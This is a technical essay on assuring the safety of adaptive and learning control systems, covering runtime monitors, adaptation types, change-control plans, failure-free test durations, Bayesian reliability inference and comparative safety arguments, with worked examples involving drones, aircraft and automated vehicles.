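Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that adaptive AI often need not be safety-critical. They consider a plant that already has a conventional controller and an independent safety system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The owner adds an AI controller and a monitor that chooses, in each control cycle, which controller runs the next one. The AI can keep learning because they treat it as a black box in the safety argument. Its mistakes might halt production, but the safety system would still protect people, so they regard the AI as a problem of reliability rather than safety. The only safety evidence they would require is that the AI and the monitor do not impair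 the safety system.

A numerical risk criterion requires evidence of how often the shutdown system has to act. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller causes one demand every ten years, an accident happens once in 10,000 years. If the AI causes one demand a month, an accident happens about once in 83 years, even though the shutdown system is just as reliable. Winther and Fredriksen include the monitor partly to prevent frequent shutdowns, so the monitor contributes to safety even in this design.

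They also consider a plant with no independent safety system. The developers then have to show that:

- the monitor detects when the plant leaves its bounds and hands over to the old controller before the plant becomes unsafe;
- the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point;
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Whether the handover can happen in time depends on the process. A tank that takes ten minutes to overheat leaves plenty of time, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 10 metres to a pedestrian in 0.7 seconds.

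The claim about the old controller fails in the case that interested Alexander and colleagues. An aircraft with a broken wing needs an adaptive controller because a conventional one cannot fly it. Winther and Fredriksen's proposal is therefore persuasive for systems that adapt to save fuel or raise output, where a safe alternative already exists. Where a system must adapt to survive, it has no safe controller to hand over to, so the safety argument must again depend mostly on evidence about the adaptive controller.

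Even a simple monitor can become invalid. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems and collected reasons to doubt each one. Their monitor has separate guards for the surroundings, the state of the machine learning model and the system's behaviour. The guards contain no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. A guard may still fail together with the sensor it checks if both rely on the same data, and an oversensitive guard may cause danger, for example by stopping a car on a motorway. Guards may also go out of date as the sensors learn or wear out. Developers therefore have to keep checking the monitor after release, but this is easier than proving everything about a controller that modifies itself.

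### Classifying adaptations by their effect on the safety case

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types, according to whether they affect safety and how much of the safety case has to change in operation. They illustrate the types with a water heater whose controller has adjustable settings for how strongly it reacts to temperature errors. A second part of the system changes these settings so that the water reaches a new target temperature within 60 seconds. The hazard is that water leaves the heater at more than 90 °C for over 2 seconds.

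| Type | Water heater | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: does not affect safety-critical functions | A separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power in time if the water is too hot | The monitor works and adaptation cannot interfere with it |
| I: chooses among options that are safe in all permitted conditions | The system switches between ten preset groups of settings | It uses only these options, each is safe, and so is the switch |
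| II: chooses among options that are safe only in certain conditions | The system adopts aggressive settings after confirming that the incoming water is cold and fast-flowing | As for Type I, and also that the conditions hold and that the system copes if they change |
| III: creates new options in operation | The system alters a neural network and tests it in simulation before using it | The tests are suitable, the system rejects options that fail them, and it keeps monitoring the result |

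Whether a system learns does not determine its type. A heater that learns which of ten safe options works best is still Type I, because the worst it can do is choose a slow one. A continuous range of settings also qualifies if the developers have shown that every setting in it is safe, so Type I is another form of the argument from safe bounds.

Diemert and Weber define a safe adaptation as one that does not contribute to a hazard, without mentioning probability, so developers with a numerical limit have to translate the definition into rates. Suppose the limit is one overheating per million hours and each of the ten options causes at most 0.6. Any mixture of them then also causes at most 0.6, but switching between them adds to the total. If the heater switches five times an hour and each switch has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an overheating, switching adds 0.5 and raises the maximum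 to 1.1, which exceeds the limit even though every option meets it.

A Type II adaptation changes the safety case itself. The heater starts with cautious settings that suit many kinds of water supply. In a northern town, it gathers data until there is high confidence that the incoming water is fast-flowing and always below 2 °C. It then switches to the aggressive settings and adds the new conditions and the supporting data to its stored safety case. If the water warms above 2 °C in summer, it violates those conditions and the aggressive settings may overheat it. Diemert and Weber's text requires such violations to be either safely handled or acceptably improbable, but their summary table replaces "acceptably improbable" with "not possible". Only the wording in the text fits a risk criterion, and few developers could meet the requirement in the table.

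They also require each Type II adaptation to add conditions and never remove them. Read strictly, this rule stops the heater from using another Type II adaptation to return to its cautious settings in summer. The developers would have to provide that return as a separate safety measure.

In Type III, nobody has assessed the new option before the system evaluates it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the heater's candidate networks is dangerous and the simulations catch 99 per cent of these. A heater that adopts a new network every day for ten years then has about a 3.6 per cent chance of adopting a dangerous one, which amounts to about 360 heaters in 10,000. Diemert and Weber therefore want the system to monitor for early signs of trouble as well. For example, if the water has spent more than 60 seconds of the last hour within 5 per cent of the dangerous temperature, the heater resets its controller.

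Diemert and Weber have tested the classification only on this imagined heater. They accept that some adaptations may fit none of the types, and that the obligations may be too weak to convince anyone or too demanding to use. They would probably add a simple independent monitor to a real heater, which would avoid Types I to III.

### Checking the assumptions in operation

Developers can leave part of the safety argument open and complete it while the system runs. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) proposes that safety cases state their assumptions formally so that software can check some of them in operation. If a proof shows that a system is safe as long as at most one sensor has failed, the proof no longer applies after a second failure. The system could then log the problem or start a repair, depending on how serious it is.

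Choosing what to check is difficult. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby points out that checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have caught the problem, because the requirements were faulty. A check that the pumps ran at least once an hour might have caught it.

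Some assumptions are hard to check. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after a unit that measures its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty, and the unit had no reliable way to count the faults. For such cases Rushby suggests flagging any software behaviour that was not seen in tests. This is difficult for adaptive systems because they are meant to behave in new ways in new situations, so an alarm could mean either that the controller has failed or that it has adapted as intended.

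### Recalculating risk in operation

A bound that keeps risk low in ordinary conditions may increase it in an emergency. Jet engines can surge, meaning the airflow becomes unstable and they lose thrust or even destroy themselves. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues give an example in which the controllers normally keep a 6.6 per cent margin from surge and limit the turbine blades to 813 °C. If the aircraft needs full thrust to avoid a collision, a 1 per cent margin and 1,730 °C become acceptable.

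Suppose the normal limits leave a 30 per cent chance of a collision, and relaxing them reduces this to 2 per cent but adds a 3 per cent chance of losing the aircraft to an engine failure. The total risk then falls from 30 to about 5 per cent. An earlier design by the same group could not have made this change, because its neural network learnt within fixed bounds that engineers had derived before release.

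Their 2009 framework recalculates the bounds in flight. It estimates the present and future risk from each known hazard and ranks the engine's objectives accordingly. A search algorithm then looks for controller settings that serve those objectives, starting from solutions that engineers prepared for similar situations. The system checks each candidate against a detailed model of the engine and phases in the new settings, because a sudden change could itself cause a failure. It also predicts how long the plan will remain valid.

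The safety argument fails if the sensors are wrong, the model is inaccurate or the search takes too long. The framework also covers only hazards that the engineers listed in advance. Kurd and colleagues distinguish unexpected conditions from unknown ones. Overheated turbine blades, for example, are unexpected in a well-maintained engine, but analysts can still foresee them. The paper presents the framework as a concept and leaves much of the safety evidence to later work.

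Letting a system move its own bounds can also affect who controls the criterion. The regulator's limit on the risk to the aircraft can stay fixed while the engine's limits move, but only if the regulator has approved the rule for trading one danger against another. Otherwise the developer is in effect making part of the regulator's decision.

Lack of time is less of a problem for a system that can safely stop. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST, in which developers write part of the assurance case before release and the software adds the missing evidence after each change. One example is an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and switches sensors on and off when a sensor slows down or fails. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres, using no more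 than 120 joules on them. If it cannot find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it stops and waits, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. ENTRUST also assumes that the vehicle's requirements are correct, so it would keep enforcing a badly chosen limit.

Risk can also rise gradually over months. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators relax safety measures over time to improve performance and, seeing no accidents, assume the system is as safe as before. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to judge its distance from the runway's centre line. The safety measures include a fallback that disengages the network when it performs badly.

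Before release, this fallback worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 per cent. The operators later let the aircraft stray further before the fallback starts, and it fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai update the estimate by Bayes' rule, which in this case means adding the counts together:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71 per cent

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden, and feed both figures into a model of how an aircraft might run off the side of the runway. Later, the operators relax the emergency braking too.

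| Stage | Chance of running off the runway, per taxi operation | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Fallback relaxed | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.5 times |
| Emergency braking relaxed as well | 24 in 100,000 | 15 times |

The approved risk level covers the first two rows but not the third, so the calculation can reveal a breach before any aircraft leaves the runway. The ratio in the last column gives an earlier warning because it rises while the official level stays at Low.

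The example also has two weaknesses. First, adding the old tests to the new results assumes that they concern the same fallback, but the operators have changed it, and in service it works only 60 per cent of the time. Second, the starting risk of 1.6 in 100,000 already exceeds the target. Denney and Pai suggest a target of one such accident in a million taxi operations, which they convert to 1 in 100,000 for these conditions. They accept the starting risk only because they assume that the Low risk level meets the target. A developer who recalculates risk continuously should compare each result with the numerical target, not just check its risk level.

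### Changes approved in advance

Recalculation helps only if somebody has decided what changes are allowed. The adaptation template by Bloomfield and colleagues has three main claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation can handle future changes. The template also covers the risk of not changing a system, since a delayed update may leave a known defect in service. Updating a fleet in stages limits the damage from a bad update, but different versions then operate side by side, and the developers have to show that the versions interact safely.

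In 2022, Congress provided for manufacturers to get FDA approval for some changes to a device before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this applies to devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. According to Healthcare Dive, every change must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA has already authorised plans under all three of its main approval routes. According to FDA slides, the device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes.

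The manufacturer writes the acceptance criteria for each change, but the FDA reviews them before anyone has seen the results. This review makes them closer to an external criterion than the limits manufacturers set for themselves under ISO 14971.

An acceptance criterion that only compares each update with the previous version can let small increases in risk add up. For example, users of an insulin pump might have dangerously low blood sugar on 1 per cent of days. If the plan accepts any update that raises this figure by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the previous version, the figure could reach 2 per cent after ten updates. A fixed ceiling of 1.2 per cent would stop the increase after two. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass the test by luck. If each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the manufacturer tries ten, there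 is a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule, which expressly covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The rule is not yet in force for these systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

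Advance approval works best for changes the manufacturer makes deliberately, such as retraining a model or adding a sensor. For changes too frequent to approve one by one, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a monitor and agreed regions within which the system's parameters may vary. The maker of a learning insulin pump could therefore seek approval for a range of dosing rules instead of each adjustment. It would have to show that every rule in the range keeps the risk within the limit.

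## Evidence that a numerical risk limit is met

A system that meets a strict risk limit and one that exceeds it tenfold may both run for months without an accident. A short formula gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to tell them apart. For the strictest limits, that amount is more than anyone can provide, so developers have to combine testing with other evidence.

### How long a failure-free test must last

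Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If its rate is exactly at the limit L, this chance is e^(−Lt). The tester wants such a system to pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the required confidence, so the test has to last

t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ L

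For 95 per cent confidence, the test must run without a failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the limit allows, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The limit for the hypothetical drone is 2 losses of control per million flight hours from false activation. Its developers therefore need about 1.5 million flight hours without such a loss, which 1,000 drones each flying 2,000 hours a year would complete in nine months.

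If one loss occurs, the drones have to fly 2.37 million hours instead of 1.5 million. The tester now has to calculate the chance of at most one loss, which is e^(−Lt)(1 + Lt), and this falls to 5 per cent when Lt is 4.74. The table gives the figures for other cases.

| Losses during the test | Hours for 50% confidence | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 million | 1.50 million | 2.30 million |
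| 1 | 0.84 million | 2.37 million | 3.32 million |
| 2 | 1.34 million | 3.15 million | 4.20 million |

If a limit does not state a confidence level, the developer can choose one. This matters in practice because the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components.

The tester also has to set the permitted number of losses in advance. Suppose the developers plan for a failure-free test, lose one drone, and then extend the test to 2.37 million hours. A drone exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing the extension, so the real confidence is about 92 per cent.

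Systems that meet the limit often fail these tests too. A drone with half the permitted loss rate has only a 22 per cent chance of flying 1.5 million hours without a loss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build something much safer than the limit requires, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

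Splitting the claim can sometimes shorten the test. The drone's budget of 2 losses assumed 100 false activations per million hours, of which one in 50 ends in a loss. About 30,000 hours without a false activation would support the first figure. The developers could then trigger false activations deliberately, and 149 of them without a loss would support the second. Together, these tests would be far shorter than 1.5 million hours of flying. However, the confidence in both figures together could be as low as 90 per cent, and the deliberate activations have to resemble real ones.

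### The classic results on the limits of testing

Showing by testing that a system meets civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require 3 billion failure-free hours. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a similar target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

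Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose chance of failure had fallen to 8 in 10,000 per input after six fixes. According to the model, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

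Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their argument, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent. An observer who wants to give the program a 50 per cent chance of surviving another billion hours must first see it run for a billion hours without failing, or start with strong beliefs about its reliability.

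Such beliefs are hard to justify from a developer's record. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too high, since the next system is never quite like the others.

They also found that debugging has diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

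Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate the strictest requirements for complex software, and that one solution was to design systems that do not need such software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free test demands would support that figure, which is feasible for many shutdown systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) adds that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can, because a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

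### What driving records support

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known application of the formula to vehicles. Its limit is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below this limit. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

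Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo has nearly reached a distance that seemed impracticable ten years earlier, mainly because it put the cars into service without first driving the full distance as a test. Kalra and Paddock had called the distance impossible only as a requirement to be met before release.

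The 220.6 million miles that Waymo had driven by March 2026 would support a limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if nobody had died. Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so the formula for zero deaths does not apply directly, but the combined figures still give a weaker bound. Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 94 per cent, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three crashes in that distance support a limit of 3.5 per 100 million miles at 95 per cent confidence. This limit also covers fatal crashes, since they are all included in the count.

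The European figure of one death in 10 million hours is harder to support. At 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 10.8 million hours. Even if no deaths had occurred in that time, we could be only 66 per cent confident that the fleet met the figure. Reaching 95 per cent would take 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. They travel only on urban roads mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so the record provides little evidence about their safety on country roads in winter.

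### Why adaptation makes testing harder

The formula assumes one fixed system in stable conditions. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because engineers then have to estimate the rate at each moment of interest.

Suppose the drone's maker retrains the controller every month and installs it across the fleet. The 1,000 drones fly about 167,000 hours between updates. If none is lost to false activation, those hours support an upper limit of 18 losses per million flight hours, nine times the budget. If each drone instead learns by itself, the maker has 1,000 different controllers, and a year of flying by any one of them without such a loss supports a limit no lower than 1.5 losses per thousand hours.

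The maker can still add the hours together to support a weaker claim. If the fleet flies 1.5 million hours without a loss, the average rate over those hours was probably below 2 losses per million hours, even if the controllers differed and kept changing. But a few drones may be much more dangerous than the average, just as the tenants of careless landlords faced a higher risk from gas than the national death rate. The average also covers only past flights, and the regulator has to decide about future ones. Evidence from before a change counts towards the changed system only if the developers can argue that the change did not make the system less safe.

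The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong, especially when a fleet shares its software. Suppose losses come in groups of five because one storm disrupts every drone in a region. A fleet with 2 losses per million hours then has only 0.4 such storms per million hours, and its chance of completing the 1.5 million-hour test without a loss is 55 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if losses were independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) analyse this kind of problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, using a separate probability for a failure immediately after another failure.

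### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They state how probable they think each possible failure rate is (the prior), then revise these probabilities using the test results. But few people have an opinion about every possible rate, and using a mathematically convenient curve as the prior tends to add assumptions that nobody intended. When a test produces no failures, these assumptions can determine the conclusion.

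Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a probability b that the system's failure rate meets an engineering goal g, which is well below the limit L. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate any system could have, such as one fatal failure in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does. Many priors fit these statements, and Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the least favourable answer and use it.

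If the system has completed n miles without a failure, the confidence that its rate is within the limit is, to a very close approximation, at least

b·e^(−gn) ÷ [b·e^(−gn) + (1 − b)·e^(−Ln)]

In the worst case, a system that misses its goal has a rate only just above the limit, since that is the kind of bad system most likely to survive the test. Solving for the distance gives

n = ln[(C ÷ (1 − C)) × ((1 − b) ÷ b)] ÷ (L − g)

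Zhao and colleagues use the same limit as Kalra and Paddock, and a goal a hundred times stricter. The table shows their results for prior beliefs of 10 and 90 per cent. It also shows what the formula gives for two other prior beliefs and for the drone, again with a goal a hundred times stricter than the limit.

| Prior belief that the system met its goal | Death-free miles for the vehicle | Loss-free hours for the drone |
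|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 2.60 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.49 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.38 million |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor with even prior odds needs almost exactly the classical amount of testing. Strong prior belief cuts the required test distance to a quarter of the classical figure, and weak belief raises it to nearly double that figure. With any of these prior beliefs, no amount of testing can support a limit stricter than the engineering goal.

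The main danger is that a developer who chose the prior belief could in effect choose the result. In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95 per cent belief in the goal needs no test to be 95 per cent confident in the limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved as good as intended, and on evidence about simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by ordinary methods. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a developer relying on past products alone would need eight successes out of eight to justify a 90 per cent belief. An external criterion is therefore safer if the regulator also decides what counts as evidence for the prior belief.

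The method requires far more miles once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, a vehicle with a 90 per cent prior would need 79 billion miles to support a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis. A failure is strong evidence against the prior belief that the vehicle had met a far stricter goal, so that belief no longer reduces the mileage needed.

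### Replacing one version with another

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a system that developers replace with a version they think is at least as safe. The assessor now also states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, with a 90 per cent prior belief that it met its goal. The new version needs the following additional distance to support the same limit:

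| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles | Equivalent hours for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 0.10 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 0.93 million |

A one per cent doubt about a fix requires further testing more than a quarter as long as the original test. Littlewood and Strigini say such doubts should be taken seriously because there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad fix can do. A programmer who corrects a small fault may introduce a large one.

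The drone fleet flies 0.10 million hours in 19 days and 0.93 million hours in five and a half months. A maker that updates the controller monthly can finish testing each version before replacing it if it can justify 99 per cent belief each time. At 80 per cent, it would replace each version long before the tests could support the claim. A controller that adapts during each flight leaves no time for such tests.

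The new version needs 170 million miles, whereas a completely new vehicle with a 90 per cent prior would need only 69 million. The requirement is higher because the 90 per cent belief concerned the old version, and the assessor has only an 80 per cent belief that the new one is no worse. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the new version should include them instead of relying on the comparison alone.

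A very long perfect record for the old version can also increase the amount of testing the new version needs. This is because the record rules out the possibility that both versions are mediocre, but not the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to an unchanged vehicle that moves to another city, where the uncertainty is about the roads instead of the software.

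### Simulation, proof and early warnings

Simulation is most useful for functions that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme target requires only 16 days of testing. Similarly, wing damage to the drone happens once in 10,000 flight hours, but a simulator can produce thousands of cases a day. Showing that the drone's damage controller loses at most 5 per cent of damaged drones takes 59 representative cases without a loss.

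The hard part is making the cases representative. A million simulated cases would leave almost no statistical error, but they would all share any mistake in the simulator. Developers can check the simulator with a small number of real tests. Suppose it predicts losses in 1 per cent of cases, but 59 flights with deliberately damaged wings produce four losses. The prediction is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, four or more losses would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that testing and simulation may not be enough to validate an adaptive controller. They would like to measure how close it comes to saving every aircraft that any controller could save, but they doubt that there is a simple measure.

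Unlike a test result, a proof that a system stays within safe bounds remains valid as the system learns, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but not to remove the possibility that the description is wrong. In 2007, Alexander and colleagues found little established work on formal verification of adaptive systems, and thought it difficult to build models that matched both the implementation and its environment. Proof is therefore most persuasive for simple properties, such as a limit on commanded acceleration. Tests then have to support the proof's assumptions and show how much risk remains when the system stays within the bound.

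Minor incidents give the quickest evidence about a system in service. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, estimated that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is precise enough to reveal a large deterioration fairly soon.

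However, the proportion of minor incidents that become serious can change as a system learns. Suppose retraining cuts the drone's false activations from 100 to 60 per million hours, but one in 20 now ends in a loss instead of one in 50. The indicator improves by 40 per cent, but losses rise from 2 to 3 per million hours. Zhao and colleagues similarly reject safety claims that extrapolate the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automation, though they consider such predictions useful for planning. A fall in an indicator doesn't show that the system meets its limit, although a rise is a good reason to investigate.

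### Confidence in the estimate

A regulator needs to know both the estimated risk and how much confidence to place in it. One drone might have an estimated rate of 1 loss per million hours, based on a simulator that nobody has checked. Another might have an estimated rate of 1.8, based on 20 million hours of flying. Both estimates are below the limit of 2, but the second is a stronger reason for approval even though it is higher.

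Statistical confidence covers only the chance that a test gave a misleading result by luck. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording doubts about the test's assumptions separately. They regard combining the two as a research topic, and expect many developers to do it by judgement. Littlewood and Strigini offer a simple calculation for cases where engineers can estimate the probability that an assumption is false. The engineers can conservatively assume that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

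A less extreme version shows how much a small doubt matters. Suppose the drone's developers calculate 0.5 losses per million hours from false activation, using a model of turbulence. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the rate would be 100. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.5 losses per million hours

The expected rate is eleven times the calculated rate and well above the budget. Halving the calculated rate by improving the controller would reduce the expected rate only to 5.2, but halving the doubt about the model would reduce it to 3.0. The developers should therefore spend their next month on turbulence rather than the controller.

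The same developers could truthfully say they are 95 per cent confident of meeting the budget. A regulator therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the expected rate or to a rate the system meets with a given confidence. The choice also affects which prior is suitable, because a prior that is pessimistic about one of these measures can be optimistic about the other. Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior is the worst case for every purpose.

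Even a short test can remove a doubt as large as the one about turbulence. If the true rate were 100 losses per million hours, the drones would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of flying 100,000 hours without a loss. By itself, such a flight record supports a limit no lower than 30 losses per million hours. Combined with the calculation, it brings the expected rate back to about 0.5 per million. The test would often miss smaller errors, but these add less risk. A 5 per cent chance that the true rate is 5 per million would raise the expected rate only to about 0.7.

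Testing helps much less for an airliner. Suppose its engineers calculate a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 10 billion hours, well within the limit, but there is a 1 per cent chance that two sensors share a fault and that the true rate is 1 in a million. That chance alone adds 10 expected failures per billion hours, ten times the limit. An aircraft with the fault would still have a 90 per cent chance of completing 100,000 test hours without a failure, so passing the test would hardly reduce the doubt. The engineers would do better to redesign the aircraft so that its safety does not depend on the two sensors being independent.

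## Comparison with existing systems, and when an explicit criterion is better

Developers who cannot gather enough evidence to show that their system meets a strict risk limit often make a comparative argument instead: the system is acceptably safe because it is at least as safe as one already in use. Nobody has to agree on a tolerable death rate first, and people have in some sense already accepted the existing system's risk. But the existing system may be more dangerous than people realise, or too different from the new one for a useful comparison.

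### The York argument from comparison

Alexander and colleagues label their comparative argument RC1. It has three goals and an assumption:

| Part | What the developers have to show or assume | What this means for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | In normal flight, the adaptive system behaves the same as a conventional one | With intact wings, it flies like the old drone |
| G2 | It also behaves the same in abnormal conditions that a conventional system survives | It survives any damage that the old drone survives |
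| G3 | It is safe in some conditions that are unsafe for a conventional system | It survives some damage that would bring the old drone down |
| A1 | Its efforts to survive damage do not add risk where a conventional system is safe | It never crashes because it wrongly infers damage |

"The same" allows for differences too small to affect how well the aircraft flies. Alexander and colleagues expect the comparison to be harder when the old aircraft has a pilot, because human behaviour is difficult to characterise and an uncrewed aircraft may safely make manoeuvres that a piloted one should not.

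RC1 is stricter than a comparison of crash rates. Suppose the old drone survives 50 of every 100 cases of wing damage and the new one survives 60. If those 60 include only 45 of the 50 cases that the old drone survives, the new drone fails G2 even though it crashes less often. This strictness follows from the York principle that adaptation should bring a benefit without added risk. RC1 seems too strict here, since anyone living under the route is safer with the new drone. The strictness is easier to defend for G1, because a crash in normal flight destroys an aircraft that had nothing wrong with it.

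Developers can support these goals in two ways. In back-to-back testing (V1), they run the adaptive controller and conventional control laws in the same situations and compare the results. The conventional controller is used only for comparison, so the aircraft doesn't have to carry it. In V2, they show that the adaptive controller handles the aircraft adequately, without comparing it to a conventional one.

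| Region of behaviour | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Compare with conventional control laws | Show conventional handling qualities |
| Abnormal but safe for a conventional controller | Compare with conventional control laws | Show acceptable handling qualities |
| Unsafe for a conventional controller | Simulate damage that only the adaptive controller can handle | Show acceptable handling qualities, perhaps to a lower standard |

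Back-to-back tests need fewer cases than separate tests because both controllers face the same damage. In the example above, only the new drone survives in 15 of every 100 cases, and only the old one survives in 5. About 54 shared cases would give the developers an even chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the new drone survives more often. If the drones faced separate sets of cases, each would need about 130.

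However, agreement between two controllers doesn't show that either is right. If both misread a frozen airspeed sensor in the same way, a back-to-back test will find no difference. V1 also has no baseline in the region where adaptation matters most, because the conventional controller has already lost control of the aircraft. Somebody then has to define safe flight with half a wing. For V2, Alexander and colleagues suggest borrowing the hazard categories of DO-178B, and tolerating worse effects on safety and crew workload as the damage gets worse. G3 requires the new system to be safe in this region, not just safer than the old one, so even RC1 depends on an absolute standard here.

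### Comparison in law

French rail engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Cieslik and colleagues list it among the criteria widely used outside the car industry. GAMAB would allow a new metro to injure more people at its doors than the old one if it prevented enough collisions to compensate, but RC1 would not.

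GAMAB is hard to apply when no earlier machine did the same job. A driverless taxi replaces a person, so the car industry uses a related idea, positive risk balance, which requires the vehicle to perform statistically better than human drivers. Cieslik and colleagues connect it with a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations and with work on a new standard, ISO 5083.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the source of the figure of one death in 10 million hours, makes a similar comparison. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a manually driven one would therefore pass this test, although its risk balance would not be positive.

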